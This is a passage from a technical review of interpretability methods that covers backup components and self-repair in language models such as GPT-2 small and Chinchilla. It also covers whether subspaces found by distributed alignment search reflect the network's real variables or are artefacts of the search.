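Requiring a total value map, which assigns a value of V even to combinations that no input produces, rules out the cell {C₁, C₂}. If the cell is set to (1, 0), the two copies cancel out and C₃ decides the vote, so the output equals X. In the high-level model, fixing V fixes the output, so no value of V matches (1, 0). A cell with one copy also fails, because the other two copies determine the output.

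The full set {C₁, C₂, C₃} passes. Each of its eight possible combinations of values has a majority, which serves as the value of V, and the output always equals that majority. So only the full set passes if the value map must be total, while all three pairs also pass if the map can be partial.

Whether this settles where the variable is depends on how much weight we give to states that never occur naturally. The copies always agree in an ordinary run, so a researcher who wants to explain only ordinary runs has little reason to care about (1, 0). Someone who plans to edit the network has more reason to care, because an edit that misses a copy would make the copies disagree. Total maps are also rare in real networks, so this solution may work only in small examples.

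Philosophers disagree about the same structure in elections. *What caused what?* (2017) discusses a vote that candidate A wins by 11 to 0, when six votes would have been enough. A definition of causation by Joseph Halpern counts every set of six voters as a cause of the result. There are 462 such sets, and each voter belongs to 252 of them. *What caused what?* objects that this multiplies each voter's causal power beyond necessity. It argues that only one set of six is the actual cause, but that nothing determines which. In the three-copy network, Halpern's approach would correspond to accepting all three pairs, while the paper's would correspond to saying that one pair is the real site even though no experiment could identify it. The paper's approach seems odd for a network, where we already know every weight and activation.

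### A backup that wakes when the main part is missing

Hall uses simple diagrams of neurons to illustrate preemption. In one, neuron c makes neuron d fire, which makes neuron e fire. Neuron a could also make e fire through neuron b, but c inhibits b. The route through b therefore works only if c does not fire.

A small network can imitate this. Let x be −1 or 1, with a main part M and a backup B:

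M = x, B = x(1 − |M|), Y = M + B.

In an ordinary run, M is −1 or 1, so B is 0 and M determines the output. If M is 0, B equals x and determines the output. The table uses x = 1 as the base and x = −1 as the source.

| Intervention | M | B | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| M from the source | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| B from the source | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| M set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
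| Both set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M set to 0 only as an input to Y | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| M set to 0, with B from a source run where M is also 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Swapping M gives the source's output in both directions, so M has an IIA of 100 percent. Noising and denoising both succeed, and none of these tests reveals the backup. But setting M to 0 has no effect on the output, because it activates B. If the two inputs are equally common, the mean of M is also 0, so mean ablation has the same result. A researcher who relied on ablation would conclude that M is irrelevant, although M alone determines the output in every ordinary run.

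Mueller writes that in a case of preemption, simple ablations would reveal the main cause but not the backup. This is true only if the backup is imperfect. If the backup is perfect, ablations don't reveal the main cause either, and only the interchange intervention does.

The two methods can also disagree in the opposite way. When Yavuz set 12 neurons in a small Qwen model to zero, the model's preference for the right answer fell by 27 percent, but replacing their values with values from other questions had almost no effect. The model depended on these neurons, but their values were nearly the same on every question, so it did not use them to tell one question from another.

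Hall describes how looking at an intermediate step can show that the main cause matters despite the backup. If d had failed to fire, c would still have inhibited b, and e would not have fired. The counterpart in a network is path patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda describe as letting a change affect only one target component. In the second-to-last row, the output receives 0 in place of M, but the backup still receives M = 1 and stays inactive. The output falls to 0, which confirms that it depends on M.

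Finding the backup requires disabling M first. B is 0 on every ordinary input, so swapping its value changes nothing, and B looks like a dead neuron. Once M is disabled, B carries x, as the last row shows.

Interchange succeeds on M only because this backup responds to a missing value and not to a wrong one. Suppose the backup instead corrects any error, with B = x − M. B is still 0 in an ordinary run, but if a researcher swaps M to −1 in the base run, B becomes 2 and the output stays at 1. M then has an IIA of zero on pairs that differ, even though its role in ordinary runs is unchanged. Swapping M and B together gives the required output, −1 + 0 = −1, so this version needs a cell containing both.

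According to Heimersheim and Nanda, backups in language models usually replace only part of what a missing component contributed. If the backup B recovers 70 percent of the main part M's contribution, setting M to 0 lowers Y from 1 to 0.7. Ablation then still detects M, but measures only 30 percent of its contribution.

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) offers a way to detect hidden spare components of this kind. The researcher ablates a component twice, once in the full network and once with everything outside the circuit switched off. If the ablation does damage in the isolated circuit but almost none in the full network, something outside the circuit must be compensating. As a control, the paper includes a toy model with built-in redundancy, the kind of test case Mueller had called for.

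The method works on all three networks here. With B switched off, setting M to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0, but doing so in the full network leaves the output unchanged. The same contrast appears for A in the circuit {A}, and for C₁ in the circuit {C₁, C₂}. The method would miss the backup that recovers 70 percent, because the test requires the damage in the full network to be close to zero. A positive result doesn't distinguish a copy from a backup. In these small networks, a run with no intervention can distinguish them, because a copy always has the same value as the part it duplicates, while a backup stays at 0.

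## Redundancy measured in language models

### The name movers of GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) reported the first well-documented backup in a language model. They found it while studying how GPT-2 small handles the indirect object task, where "Mary" is the right answer and "John" the wrong one. They traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Three of these heads, which they call name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0), attend from the end of the sentence to "Mary" and raise its score as the next word. Two others, the negative name movers (10.7 and 11.10), lower the score of the name they attend to.

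On average, the model scored the right name 3.56 points above the other one. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers by replacing their outputs with averages over sentences that contained three unrelated names, this margin fell by only 5 percent. Eight other heads, which they called backup name movers, now had a strong direct effect on the answer, meaning they added to its score without going through later heads.

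In ordinary runs, four of the backups behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, and the other two copy the subject's name, which is the wrong answer. A smaller circuit without the backups or the negative name movers came within about 0.1 points of the full model's margin, so a test of faithfulness gives no reason to include them, just as it gave no reason to include the second copy in the "or" network. Even the full circuit of 26 heads is incomplete. For some sets of heads found by a greedy search, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model gave margins up to 3.09 points apart.

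### The same heads measured again

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the name movers and found that the margin on their sentences fell from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads roughly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68. These heads are therefore somewhere between a pure backup, which would have contributed nothing before the removal, and a pure copy, which would have contributed the same amount before and after. Their contribution grew gradually as Gong and colleagues removed more of the name movers.

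Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the two separate removals. To check that the backups' response preserves the behaviour, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers while holding the backups at their ordinary outputs. This reduced the margin by a further 0.57 points. When they did the same with eight heads picked by their own method, the loss was 0.90 points, so the 2022 list probably omits some of the heads that matter.

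Their method ranks each head by how much more damage removing it does after the name movers have been removed. A documented backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method they tested that uses only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure was 40 percent, no better than chance. The backups therefore respond specifically to the loss of the name movers.

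The evidence is weaker outside this task. The ranking agreed with measured repair in eleven of twelve tests involving several kinds of head, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the method picked more useful heads than random selection did, but it beat simply choosing the next-strongest heads of the same type in only five of them.

All these tests remove heads. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, instead patched heads with values from other sentences, in both directions. For a clean input c, a corrupted input d and one part of the network, they define the interaction as

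Y(c) − Y(d, with the part from c) − Y(c, with the part from d) + Y(d).

The interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for one copy in the "or" network, 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for one copy in the "and" network, and 0 if the network averages its copies. A negative interaction therefore suggests redundancy. In GPT-2 small, the interaction was negative for name mover 9.9 and the backup name movers, and positive for head 8.6, one of the heads that turn the name movers' attention away from the subject.

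The strength of these interactions depends on the choice of sentences. When the corrupted sentence exchanged the two names, noising and denoising ranked the heads in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.92). When it contained three unrelated names, the correlation was 0.51. A researcher could therefore find much or little redundancy in the same heads, depending on the sentences used.

Joint patching can also have a smaller effect than expected. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that patching all 144 heads lowered the margin by 3.68 points, while patching only the circuit's 26 heads lowered it by about 4.7. The remaining heads evidently push towards the wrong name once the circuit no longer supplies the right one.

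An interchange on this circuit would use a source sentence with the two names exchanged. If a researcher swapped only the name movers' activations, the backups would still be processing the base sentence and could push the output towards the correct name for that sentence. Swapping the backups' activations as well should move the output further towards the correct name for the source.

### Repair in larger models

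In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for the same behaviour in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer model. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. On each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how the direct effects of all later layers changed.

When a layer of attention heads was replaced, a later attention layer often increased its support for the model's top answer, which is called the Hydra effect after the many-headed monster. Some later feed-forward blocks that normally lower the top answer's score also lowered it less. Around the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost score. Their shares changed with depth, and when the attention heads in layer 23 were replaced, almost all of the response came from the feed-forward blocks.

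Wang and colleagues guessed that backups come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Chinchilla 7B also has backups but was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation, though it may still have contributed in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training sometimes breaks parts of a network by accident, which would favor robustness as dropout does.

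Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single heads and from narrow tasks to ordinary text, including a million tokens for the model Pythia-1B. They define self-repair as

change in the right word's score − change in the head's direct contribution.

If a head contributes 0.5 points and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. By this measure, self-repair occurs for many heads in the later layers of several model families. It is usually incomplete and varies greatly from one word to the next, and sometimes the model does better without the head.

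Some of this repair involves no other component at all. Before computing its final scores, a model divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division scales up everything that remains. If r is the old size divided by the new one, the score changes by

(r − 1) × old score + r × change in the head's contribution.

With an old score of 15, r = 1.02 and a lost contribution of 0.5, the change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so normalization alone hides more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda attribute roughly 30 percent of self-repair to normalization, but they treat this figure as a rough guide. Normalization can't explain most of the backups' response in the indirect object circuit, because they kept about 80 percent of it when Gong and colleagues held the normalization fixed.

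McGrath and colleagues had seen the second mechanism in feed-forward blocks, and Rushing and Nanda traced much of it to small sets of neurons. These neurons normally counteract a head's contribution, and they do so less when the head is removed. In Llama-7B, the most responsive neuron often restored at least a tenth of the head's contribution by itself. Different neurons did this on different prompts. In one test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16 percent of the words examined.

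Rushing and Nanda also found that the backup name movers move names in some other texts. When they gave these heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the heads started moving names there too. They speculate that many heads can move names, and that the first to do so produces a signal that the task is done. The labels "name mover" and "backup" would then describe which head acts first rather than two kinds of head. Rushing and Nanda also note that some heads with more basic functions don't seem to undergo repair.

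### Repair without a backup

A neuron that offsets a head's output in proportion to that output offsets less when the head is removed, but it does not replace anything the head supplied. Suppose a network has a main part M = x, a second part B = −0.4M, and an output Y = M + B. When x = 1, M contributes 1 and B subtracts 0.4, so Y = 0.6. Removing M also reduces B to 0, so the output falls by 0.6 instead of 1. The difference of 0.4 is measured as self-repair, even though the network has lost x entirely.

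The table compares this network with a plain copy and with the two kinds of backup from the earlier small networks. All four add M and B. The base input is x = 1 and the source input is x = −1.

| Second part | Y normally | Y with M set to 0 | Self-repair | Y with M swapped | Y with M and B swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy, B = x | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Backup for a missing value, B = x(1 − \|M\|) | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
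| Backup that corrects errors, B = x − M | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Counterweight, B = −0.4M | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

Studies of self-repair cannot detect a plain copy, because its output does not change when the other copy is removed. They do detect counterweights, but these can look like partial backups. An interchange intervention distinguishes the two, because swapping a copy or an error-correcting backup along with M changes the result, while swapping a counterweight along with M does not, since its output already follows M.

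McGrath and colleagues therefore found both kinds of response. The attention layers that increase their support look like backups, so a full interchange would probably have to include them. The feed-forward blocks look like counterweights, so a researcher could let them recompute their outputs.

### Every ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (October 2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that counterweights explain much more of self-repair than researchers had thought. They object that ablation tests a part at only one strength, which nobody has chosen deliberately. A test at one strength can't distinguish other parts that switch on when a signal is lost from those that were responding to its strength all along.

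Their remedy is a scale for interventions. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on a false one that is otherwise identical. The midpoint m is 4, and the true statement lies h = 2 above it. Setting the neuron to a value v on the true statement gives a dose of

λ = (v − m)/h.

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, a dose of 0 removes the difference between true and false, and a dose of −1 is a full interchange with the other statement. Setting this neuron to zero is meant as a deletion, but it gives a dose of −2, which is well past the value for a false statement. If the activations were 4.2 and 3.8 instead, setting it to zero would give a dose of −20.

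Replacing a head with its average value has the same problem. When Ahmad and colleagues did this to name mover head 9.6 in GPT-2 small, the dose was outside the normal range of −1 to 1 for 40 percent of sentence pairs. Replacing a head with its value from a random prompt makes the dose random too, which might explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found.

In the main experiment, four models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) classified factual statements as true or false. Ahmad and colleagues selected neurons and other directions whose output raises or lowers the scores of words such as "true", "wrong" or "lie". In each model, one or two neurons appeared central to the verdict. Replacing their values with those from the opposite statement reduced the margin between "true" and "false" by 53 to 57 percent.

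Swapping the network's entire state would reverse the margin, a change of 200 percent. Swapping only the core neurons reduced the margin by more than half, so by that standard they carry only 26 to 28 percent of the difference between a true and a false statement. The models still favored their original verdict on average after this swap, so an interchange would need to include other parts of the network to change the verdict.

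### The straight-line law

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how 81 directions downstream of the core respond to its dose. They set the core to a given dose, swapped one downstream direction with its value on the opposite statement (with that statement's core at a matching dose), and recorded how far the margin fell. This fall is the direction's contribution E. It is positive if the direction supports the verdict and negative if it works against it. Between doses of −1 and 1, they found approximately

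E(λ) = c + γλ,

where c is the direction's contribution when the core carries no signal and γ is the strength of its link to the core. They call a direction a counterweight if γ is negative and a relay if it is positive.

One neuron in the last layer of Mistral has c ≈ −0.39 and γ ≈ −0.40. In an ordinary run, it contributes −0.39 − 0.40 = −0.79, so it works against the right verdict. Its contribution is −0.39 at a dose of 0 and about zero at a dose of −1. An ablation that lands at a dose of 0 would therefore raise the contribution by 0.40. This looks like repair, but the neuron is only opposing the core less strongly. In this sense, Ahmad and colleagues describe apparent repair as the release of opposition that was already present.

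Of the 81 directions, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The ratio may not hold more widely, since Ahmad and colleagues chose the directions for their vocabulary. They fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested it at ½ and −½. The lines accounted for 65 to 91 percent of the variation at the new doses, depending on the model, with a typical error of 9 percent of a direction's range. The link also seems to be built into the weights, since directions whose input weights better matched the core's output tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. Normalization explained at most 4.5 percent of the responses they checked.

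This is good evidence against a sudden switch, at least for the directions tested, but weaker evidence that the response is an exactly straight line. The test for the 68 checked only whether the slope was zero, and a slightly curved line predicted the new doses better. Beyond a full interchange, the responses level off and the law fails.

### What a falling line leaves open

A negative slope alone does not show that a part opposes anything. We can see this in the four small networks by computing B's contribution in the same way at five doses of M.

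| Second part | λ = 1 | λ = ½ | λ = 0 | λ = −½ | λ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Backup for a missing value | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Backup that corrects errors | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Counterweight | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The error-correcting backup also follows a straight line with a negative slope, because x − M is a copy of x plus a counterweight to M. At a dose of 1 it contributes zero, whereas a pure counterweight's contribution is negative. Only the backup for a missing value has a peak.

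The Mistral neuron is clearly a counterweight, since it works against the verdict in ordinary runs. The indirect object circuit is a harder case. Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 together and measured ten heads in the next two layers. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. The negative name mover 10.7 had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89. Five of the seven backups they could reach also followed the law, but with slopes of only −0.02 to −0.13. The other two backups barely responded.

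Most of the compensation in this experiment seems to come from head 10.7 weakening its opposition. That head fits the idea of a standing opposition very well. The backups fit it less well, because Gong and colleagues found that they jointly support the right name even before the name movers are removed. Their measurement counts only direct effects, so the comparison is imperfect. The backups look more like partial copies that also respond weakly to the name movers. If so, leaving head 10.7 out of an interchange would do little harm, because its output depends on the name movers, but leaving out the backups would omit their own information about the names.

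Ahmad and colleagues' one exception supports their account. Head 11.10, the other negative name mover, responded nonlinearly, but its response became linear when they also controlled the dose of head 10.7, apparently because 11.10 had been getting much of its signal through 10.7.

The paper makes only limited claims about how far the law extends, since the main experiment covers one task with a one-word answer and the test on GPT-2 covers ten heads. It also states that its results do not rule out a true switch elsewhere, meaning a part that has almost no link to the core in ordinary runs and becomes active only after an ablation.

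### Copies that are active at the same time

Two other recent studies compare joint and single removals and find opposite patterns. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) examined the components that make language models overstate their confidence in their answers. Removing the top ten together had a much larger effect than removing any one, but a far smaller effect than the sum of the ten separate removals. If the components were redundant copies, the joint effect would be larger than the sum. Components that pass a signal along a chain would produce the observed pattern, because breaking any link does much of the damage. If these components form a chain, an interchange at a single link could be enough.

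*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) tested a language model with feed-forward units built to compute logical operations. One unit distinguished function words, such as "the" and "of", from content words. Removing this unit barely changed the model's predictions, but removing the corresponding direction from the whole layer's output harmed them 148 times as much as removing a random direction. The paper concludes that training spreads each feature over many redundant carriers. The two removals don't show whether these carriers are copies or many small contributions that add up. Either way, a swap along that direction in the layer's output would cover all the carriers in the layer at once.

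The two core neurons that Ahmad and colleagues found in Gemma, Qwen and Mistral are better candidates for simultaneous copies, because both support the verdict in an ordinary run. A small dose change to both neurons affected downstream directions more than the sum of the effects of changing each alone. Each neuron evidently keeps supplying part of the signal when the other is disturbed. But neither is sufficient for the verdict, since even swapping both usually doesn't change it.

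None of these measurements shows simultaneous overdetermination in the strict sense Mueller was looking for. Yavuz's disjoint groups of neurons, each able to flip an answer, come closest, but their effects on the margin are mostly additive. Strict cases may be rare because, as Wang and colleagues suggest, training is unlikely to favor two parts that do exactly the same thing on all texts rather than just on one narrow dataset.

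## Whether a learned subspace belongs to the network or to the search

When distributed alignment search (DAS) succeeds, the network may use the learned direction to carry the variable, or the search may have found a way to force the right answer through a route that the network doesn't normally use. A search over every mixture of thousands of neurons has many more chances to find such a route than a search over single neurons.

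### A direction that works for the wrong reason

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example with three hidden neurons. The network copies its input x to its output Y:

H1 = x, H2 = 0, H3 = x, Y = 0·H1 + 2·H2 + 1·H3.

Only H3 carries x to the output. H1 also holds x, but the output does not depend on H1, so Makelov and colleagues call it disconnected. H2 could change the output but is 0 on every input, so they call it dormant.

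Patching along the direction halfway between H1 and H2 moves the base's hidden state to match the source's in that direction. If x is 1 on the base and 5 on the source, this adds 2 to both H1 and H2.

| Swap | Hidden values (H1, H2, H3) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| H1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| H2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| H3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Halfway between H1 and H2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

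Swapping in the source's value along the halfway direction produces the source's answer for every pair of inputs, so the direction's interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100 percent, even though H3 still holds the base's value. The value along this direction differs between inputs only because of H1, and changing it affects the output only because of H2.

### The feed-forward block in layer 8

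Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. Heads in layers 7 and 8 write the position of the subject's name to the residual stream, and the name movers in layers 9 and 10 read it. The feed-forward block in layer 8 lies between them, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little. DAS nevertheless found a direction in the activations of the block's 3,072 neurons that shifts the answer. The block's output has only 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in which its neurons can vary have no effect on later layers.

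The table shows what percentage of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed, and how often the patched model gave the other name. Removing 100 percent leaves the model with no preference on average, and a negative percentage means its preference grew.

| Patch | Block: preference removed | Block: answers changed | Residual stream: preference removed | Residual stream: answers changed |
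|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole state | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Learned direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Ignored part alone | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

For the direction learned in the MLP block, removing the part that later layers ignore eliminates most of the effect, although that part does nothing by itself. For the direction learned in the residual stream, removing the corresponding part changes the effect little. No direction in the residual stream is ignored by every later component, so Makelov and colleagues used the part that the name mover heads don't read. The residual-stream direction also resembles the one to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

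Makelov and colleagues' best evidence that the search created the effect comes from a block with random weights. They gave it the same inputs as the real block, used DAS to find a direction among its neurons, and patched along that direction. They then added the resulting change in its output to the real block's output. This direction had a larger effect than the one found in the real block, although random weights can't have learned anything about names. They therefore expect such directions in most feed-forward blocks between a component that writes a feature and one that reads it.

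The same problem affects attempts to locate facts by editing them. ROME changes a fact by slightly editing one block's weights. Makelov and colleagues found that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, these edits are nearly equivalent to an intervention along one direction, and that the intervention stops working without the part of that direction that the network ignores. This could explain why other researchers could edit facts in layers that don't seem to store them.

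Makelov and colleagues recommend several checks:

- Remove the ignored part of the direction and patch again. If the effect survives, the direction probably isn't an illusion of this kind.
- Compare how widely real inputs spread along the ignored part and along the rest. A dormant part barely varies.
- Search in bottlenecks such as the residual stream, which no earlier component can bypass at that position.
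- Find out which components write to the direction and which read from it, instead of relying only on the final answer.

### The case for calling it a discovery

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that networks represent things as patterns across neurons, and that there is no reason to expect the pattern earlier layers produce to match the one later layers read. In the three-neuron network, real inputs move the hidden state only along (1, 0, 1), while the output reads it along (0, 2, 1). An accurate description of how a network represents x will therefore usually include a component that doesn't affect later layers.

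They also point out that the halfway direction looks quite reasonable in other coordinates. The network's output can be written as

Y = (H1 + H2) + (H2 − H1) + H3,

and on any real input the three terms are x, −x and x. Under this description, the network copies its input twice and cancels one of the copies. Swapping H1 + H2 replaces one copy and swapping H3 replaces the other, and either swap gives the source's answer. Nothing in linear algebra makes the original neurons the correct coordinates, so the network has more than one correct abstraction.

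Makelov and colleagues agree that the labels are artificial in the small network, but they object to applying this reasoning to GPT-2, where it would require mixing activations from different kinds of component, such as heads and feed-forward blocks. They also doubt that successive blocks would each contain strong signals that cancel almost exactly. The random-weights result supports them on this point, because if the search succeeds equally well in an untrained block, its success is weak evidence of what the trained block does.

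Wu and colleagues have a better case against one of the proposed checks. They split H3, the neuron that carries the signal to the output, into an ignored part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a remainder (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along the remainder raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would reject H3 as well. The 1.8 depends on leaving the remainder at its original length. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling it to length one, as Makelov and colleagues' code does, would make matters worse, but the output is then exactly 5. The halfway direction also gives 5, so even with rescaling the check can't distinguish the two directions in the example meant to introduce it.

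They also read the GPT-2 result as a failure to find anything, because the learned direction in the block changed the answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, in a model that gets the task right 91.6 percent of the time. They add that a patch can remove half of a model's preference without changing any answers, for example by lowering the right answer's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components share the position signal, so one of them could matter a great deal without changing the answer on its own.

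Wu and colleagues ran DAS on each attention head in layer 8 separately, and the IIA was 0 percent for every head. The two most important heads together stayed below 20 percent, the attention block's whole output reached about 48 percent, and the residual stream after the layer reached about 70 percent. This is good evidence that the position variable is distributed across heads, but it also weakens their argument about the feed-forward block. If an IIA of 4.2 percent means that a site has nothing to do with the variable, then 0 percent should rule out every head in layer 8, yet the heads carry the variable together.

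The reply's criticism of the experiments on facts is more convincing. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction can pass that test by producing one particular answer, without representing anything that applies to other facts. The two groups overlap, since Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

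### Why a part can have a larger effect than the whole

In the residual stream, the learned direction removed 140.7 percent of the model's preference, while the whole state removed 123.6 percent. Tanyel and Ayvaz explain how a direction can have a larger effect than the whole state that contains it.

Let Δ be the change in a site's state from base to source, and let w be the gradient, which gives how quickly the output score rises as the state moves in each direction. To first order, meaning that the effects of curvature are left out, whole-state patching changes the score by w·Δ. Patching along a direction d of length one changes it by

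(w·d)(d·Δ).

For a complete set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to w·Δ, so one part exceeds the total exactly when the remaining parts together move the score the opposite way.

In their two-dimensional example, Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), so the input changes only the first coordinate, but the output depends equally on both.

| Patch | Movement of the state | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
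| Whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Along the variable, (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Halfway between Δ and w | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| Perpendicular to the halfway direction | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

The halfway direction scores higher than the whole state because it moves the second coordinate, which the input never changes. In the whole state, the perpendicular part moves that coordinate back. The variable's own direction also scores lower than the halfway direction, so the extra 0.207 does not mean that the halfway direction isolates the variable more cleanly.

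If w were (0, 1), the output would not depend on anything that the input changes. Patching the whole state would have no effect, but patching along the halfway direction would still change the score by 0.5. This is the structure of Makelov and colleagues' illusion, with one disconnected coordinate and one dormant one.

### How the training objective chooses the effect

DAS usually trains with cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as a direction makes the source's answer more probable. To test whether this causes the excess, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions at the readout, where whole-state patching always gives the total effect T. They used 90 tasks and 14 models ranging from 124 million to 32 billion parameters, and 1,168 task-model pairs remained after exclusions.

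With cross-entropy, the learned direction's effect exceeded T in 1,103 of these combinations. The median effect was between 1.64T and 3.00T, depending on the model. Training from the same starting directions with a squared error, which penalized effects both above and below T, typically gave an effect within about 3 percent of T. The network and the data were the same, so most of the excess must have come from the objective.

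Their theory also predicts how large the excess can get. When all pairs contrast the same two answers, the largest possible effect is approximately

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

times T, where θ is the angle between the average change in the state and the direction that the output reads. In the two-dimensional example, θ is 45 degrees, which gives 1.207. The median angle in the models was 79.7 degrees, which gives about 3.3.

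Minimizing squared error from T should produce an effect near T, so this agreement doesn't show that the new direction is the network's variable. Many directions can have the same effect. In the two-dimensional example, patching along w also changes the score by exactly 1, although w is 45 degrees from the variable's direction. The halfway direction in the three-neuron network also matches whole-state patching exactly. Comparing effect sizes can reveal an inflated effect, but it can't confirm that a direction is the right one.

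Inside the network, DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 sites that Tanyel and Ayvaz mapped. At 4,300 sites, it changed the output even though whole-state patching had no clearly positive effect in its best context. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 0.04T.

A few of the excesses were large. In the film review that Qwen2.5-0.5B completes, patching the whole state of the verb at layer 10 changes the score by 0.09T, while patching only the learned direction changes it by 0.86T. Patching the learned direction increases the last word's attention to the verb. When Tanyel and Ayvaz froze the attention patterns at their base values, the direction's effect fell to 0.09T. Across all sites, freezing attention removed 58 percent of the total excess.

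Using T as the target for the squared error doesn't work well inside a network, because a single site usually produces only part of T. The learned effects still typically exceeded those of whole-state patching by 0.09T. Using each site's own whole-state effect as the target removed most of the excess. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore recommend reporting the whole-state effect beside every learned effect, along with the share of the learned effect that remains when attention is frozen. If only the learned direction has an effect, they advise against treating that effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

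This changes how to interpret scores on CausalGym, a benchmark that ranks methods by the size of their effects. DAS scores a median of two to three times as high as whole-state patching, but Tanyel and Ayvaz found that almost all of the difference is excess.

### States that no input produces

The halfway direction in the three-neuron network sets H2 to 2, a value it never has on a real input. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that interventions often produce states that real inputs don't. Suppose the natural states for one class fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. They prove that mixing coordinates can produce a state outside almost any shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes.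 They also measured a shift away from the natural distribution for DAS, sparse autoencoders and patches that add the average difference between two classes.

An intervention can be harmless even if it moves activations outside their natural range. In the network that tells French cities from German ones, the distributed swap left the neurons in a pattern that no city produces, but the answer was still right because the next layer uses only one sum of the four neurons. Grant and colleagues place changes that don't affect the result of later computation in the behavioural null-space. Such changes are harmless to a claim about what the later layers compute as a whole, but they may matter to a claim about a step within them.

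The harmful cases, which Grant and colleagues call pernicious, involve hidden pathways that are inactive on natural inputs. In their example, a hidden unit computes ReLU(a + b − c − d), which is 0 for every natural state of classes A and B. A researcher takes the class B state (0, 0, 1, 0) and adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The unit's activation rises to 0.5, and this unit alone changes the answer to A. The patch therefore produces the expected answer through a pathway that class A inputs never use.

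A patched state can also seem harmless until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend their example with a third class, C, and an extra context value. At a context value of 0.8, the patched state scores 0.25 for A and B but 0.3 for C, which would score −0.2 without the patch. An experiment that used only contexts below 0.75 would miss this side effect.

Grant and colleagues reduce the problem by training DAS to keep patched states close to natural states that have the intended values of the variables. On the Alpaca price task, a small amount of this training brought the states closer without lowering IIA. In a synthetic test, training with only this objective reduced the distance between patched and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007 while IIA stayed above 99 percent, and the resulting alignments transferred better to new classes. But a small departure from natural states can still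 activate a hidden pathway, and they have no general method for identifying which departures are harmful.

*reward-lens* (2026), a later software library, tries to detect them by flagging patched activations that lie unusually far from natural ones. It classifies a flagged activation as pernicious if the patch has at least 10 percent of the original effect, and as harmless otherwise. This rule is crude, because it would also flag a patch that changes the right variable but happens to leave the natural range.

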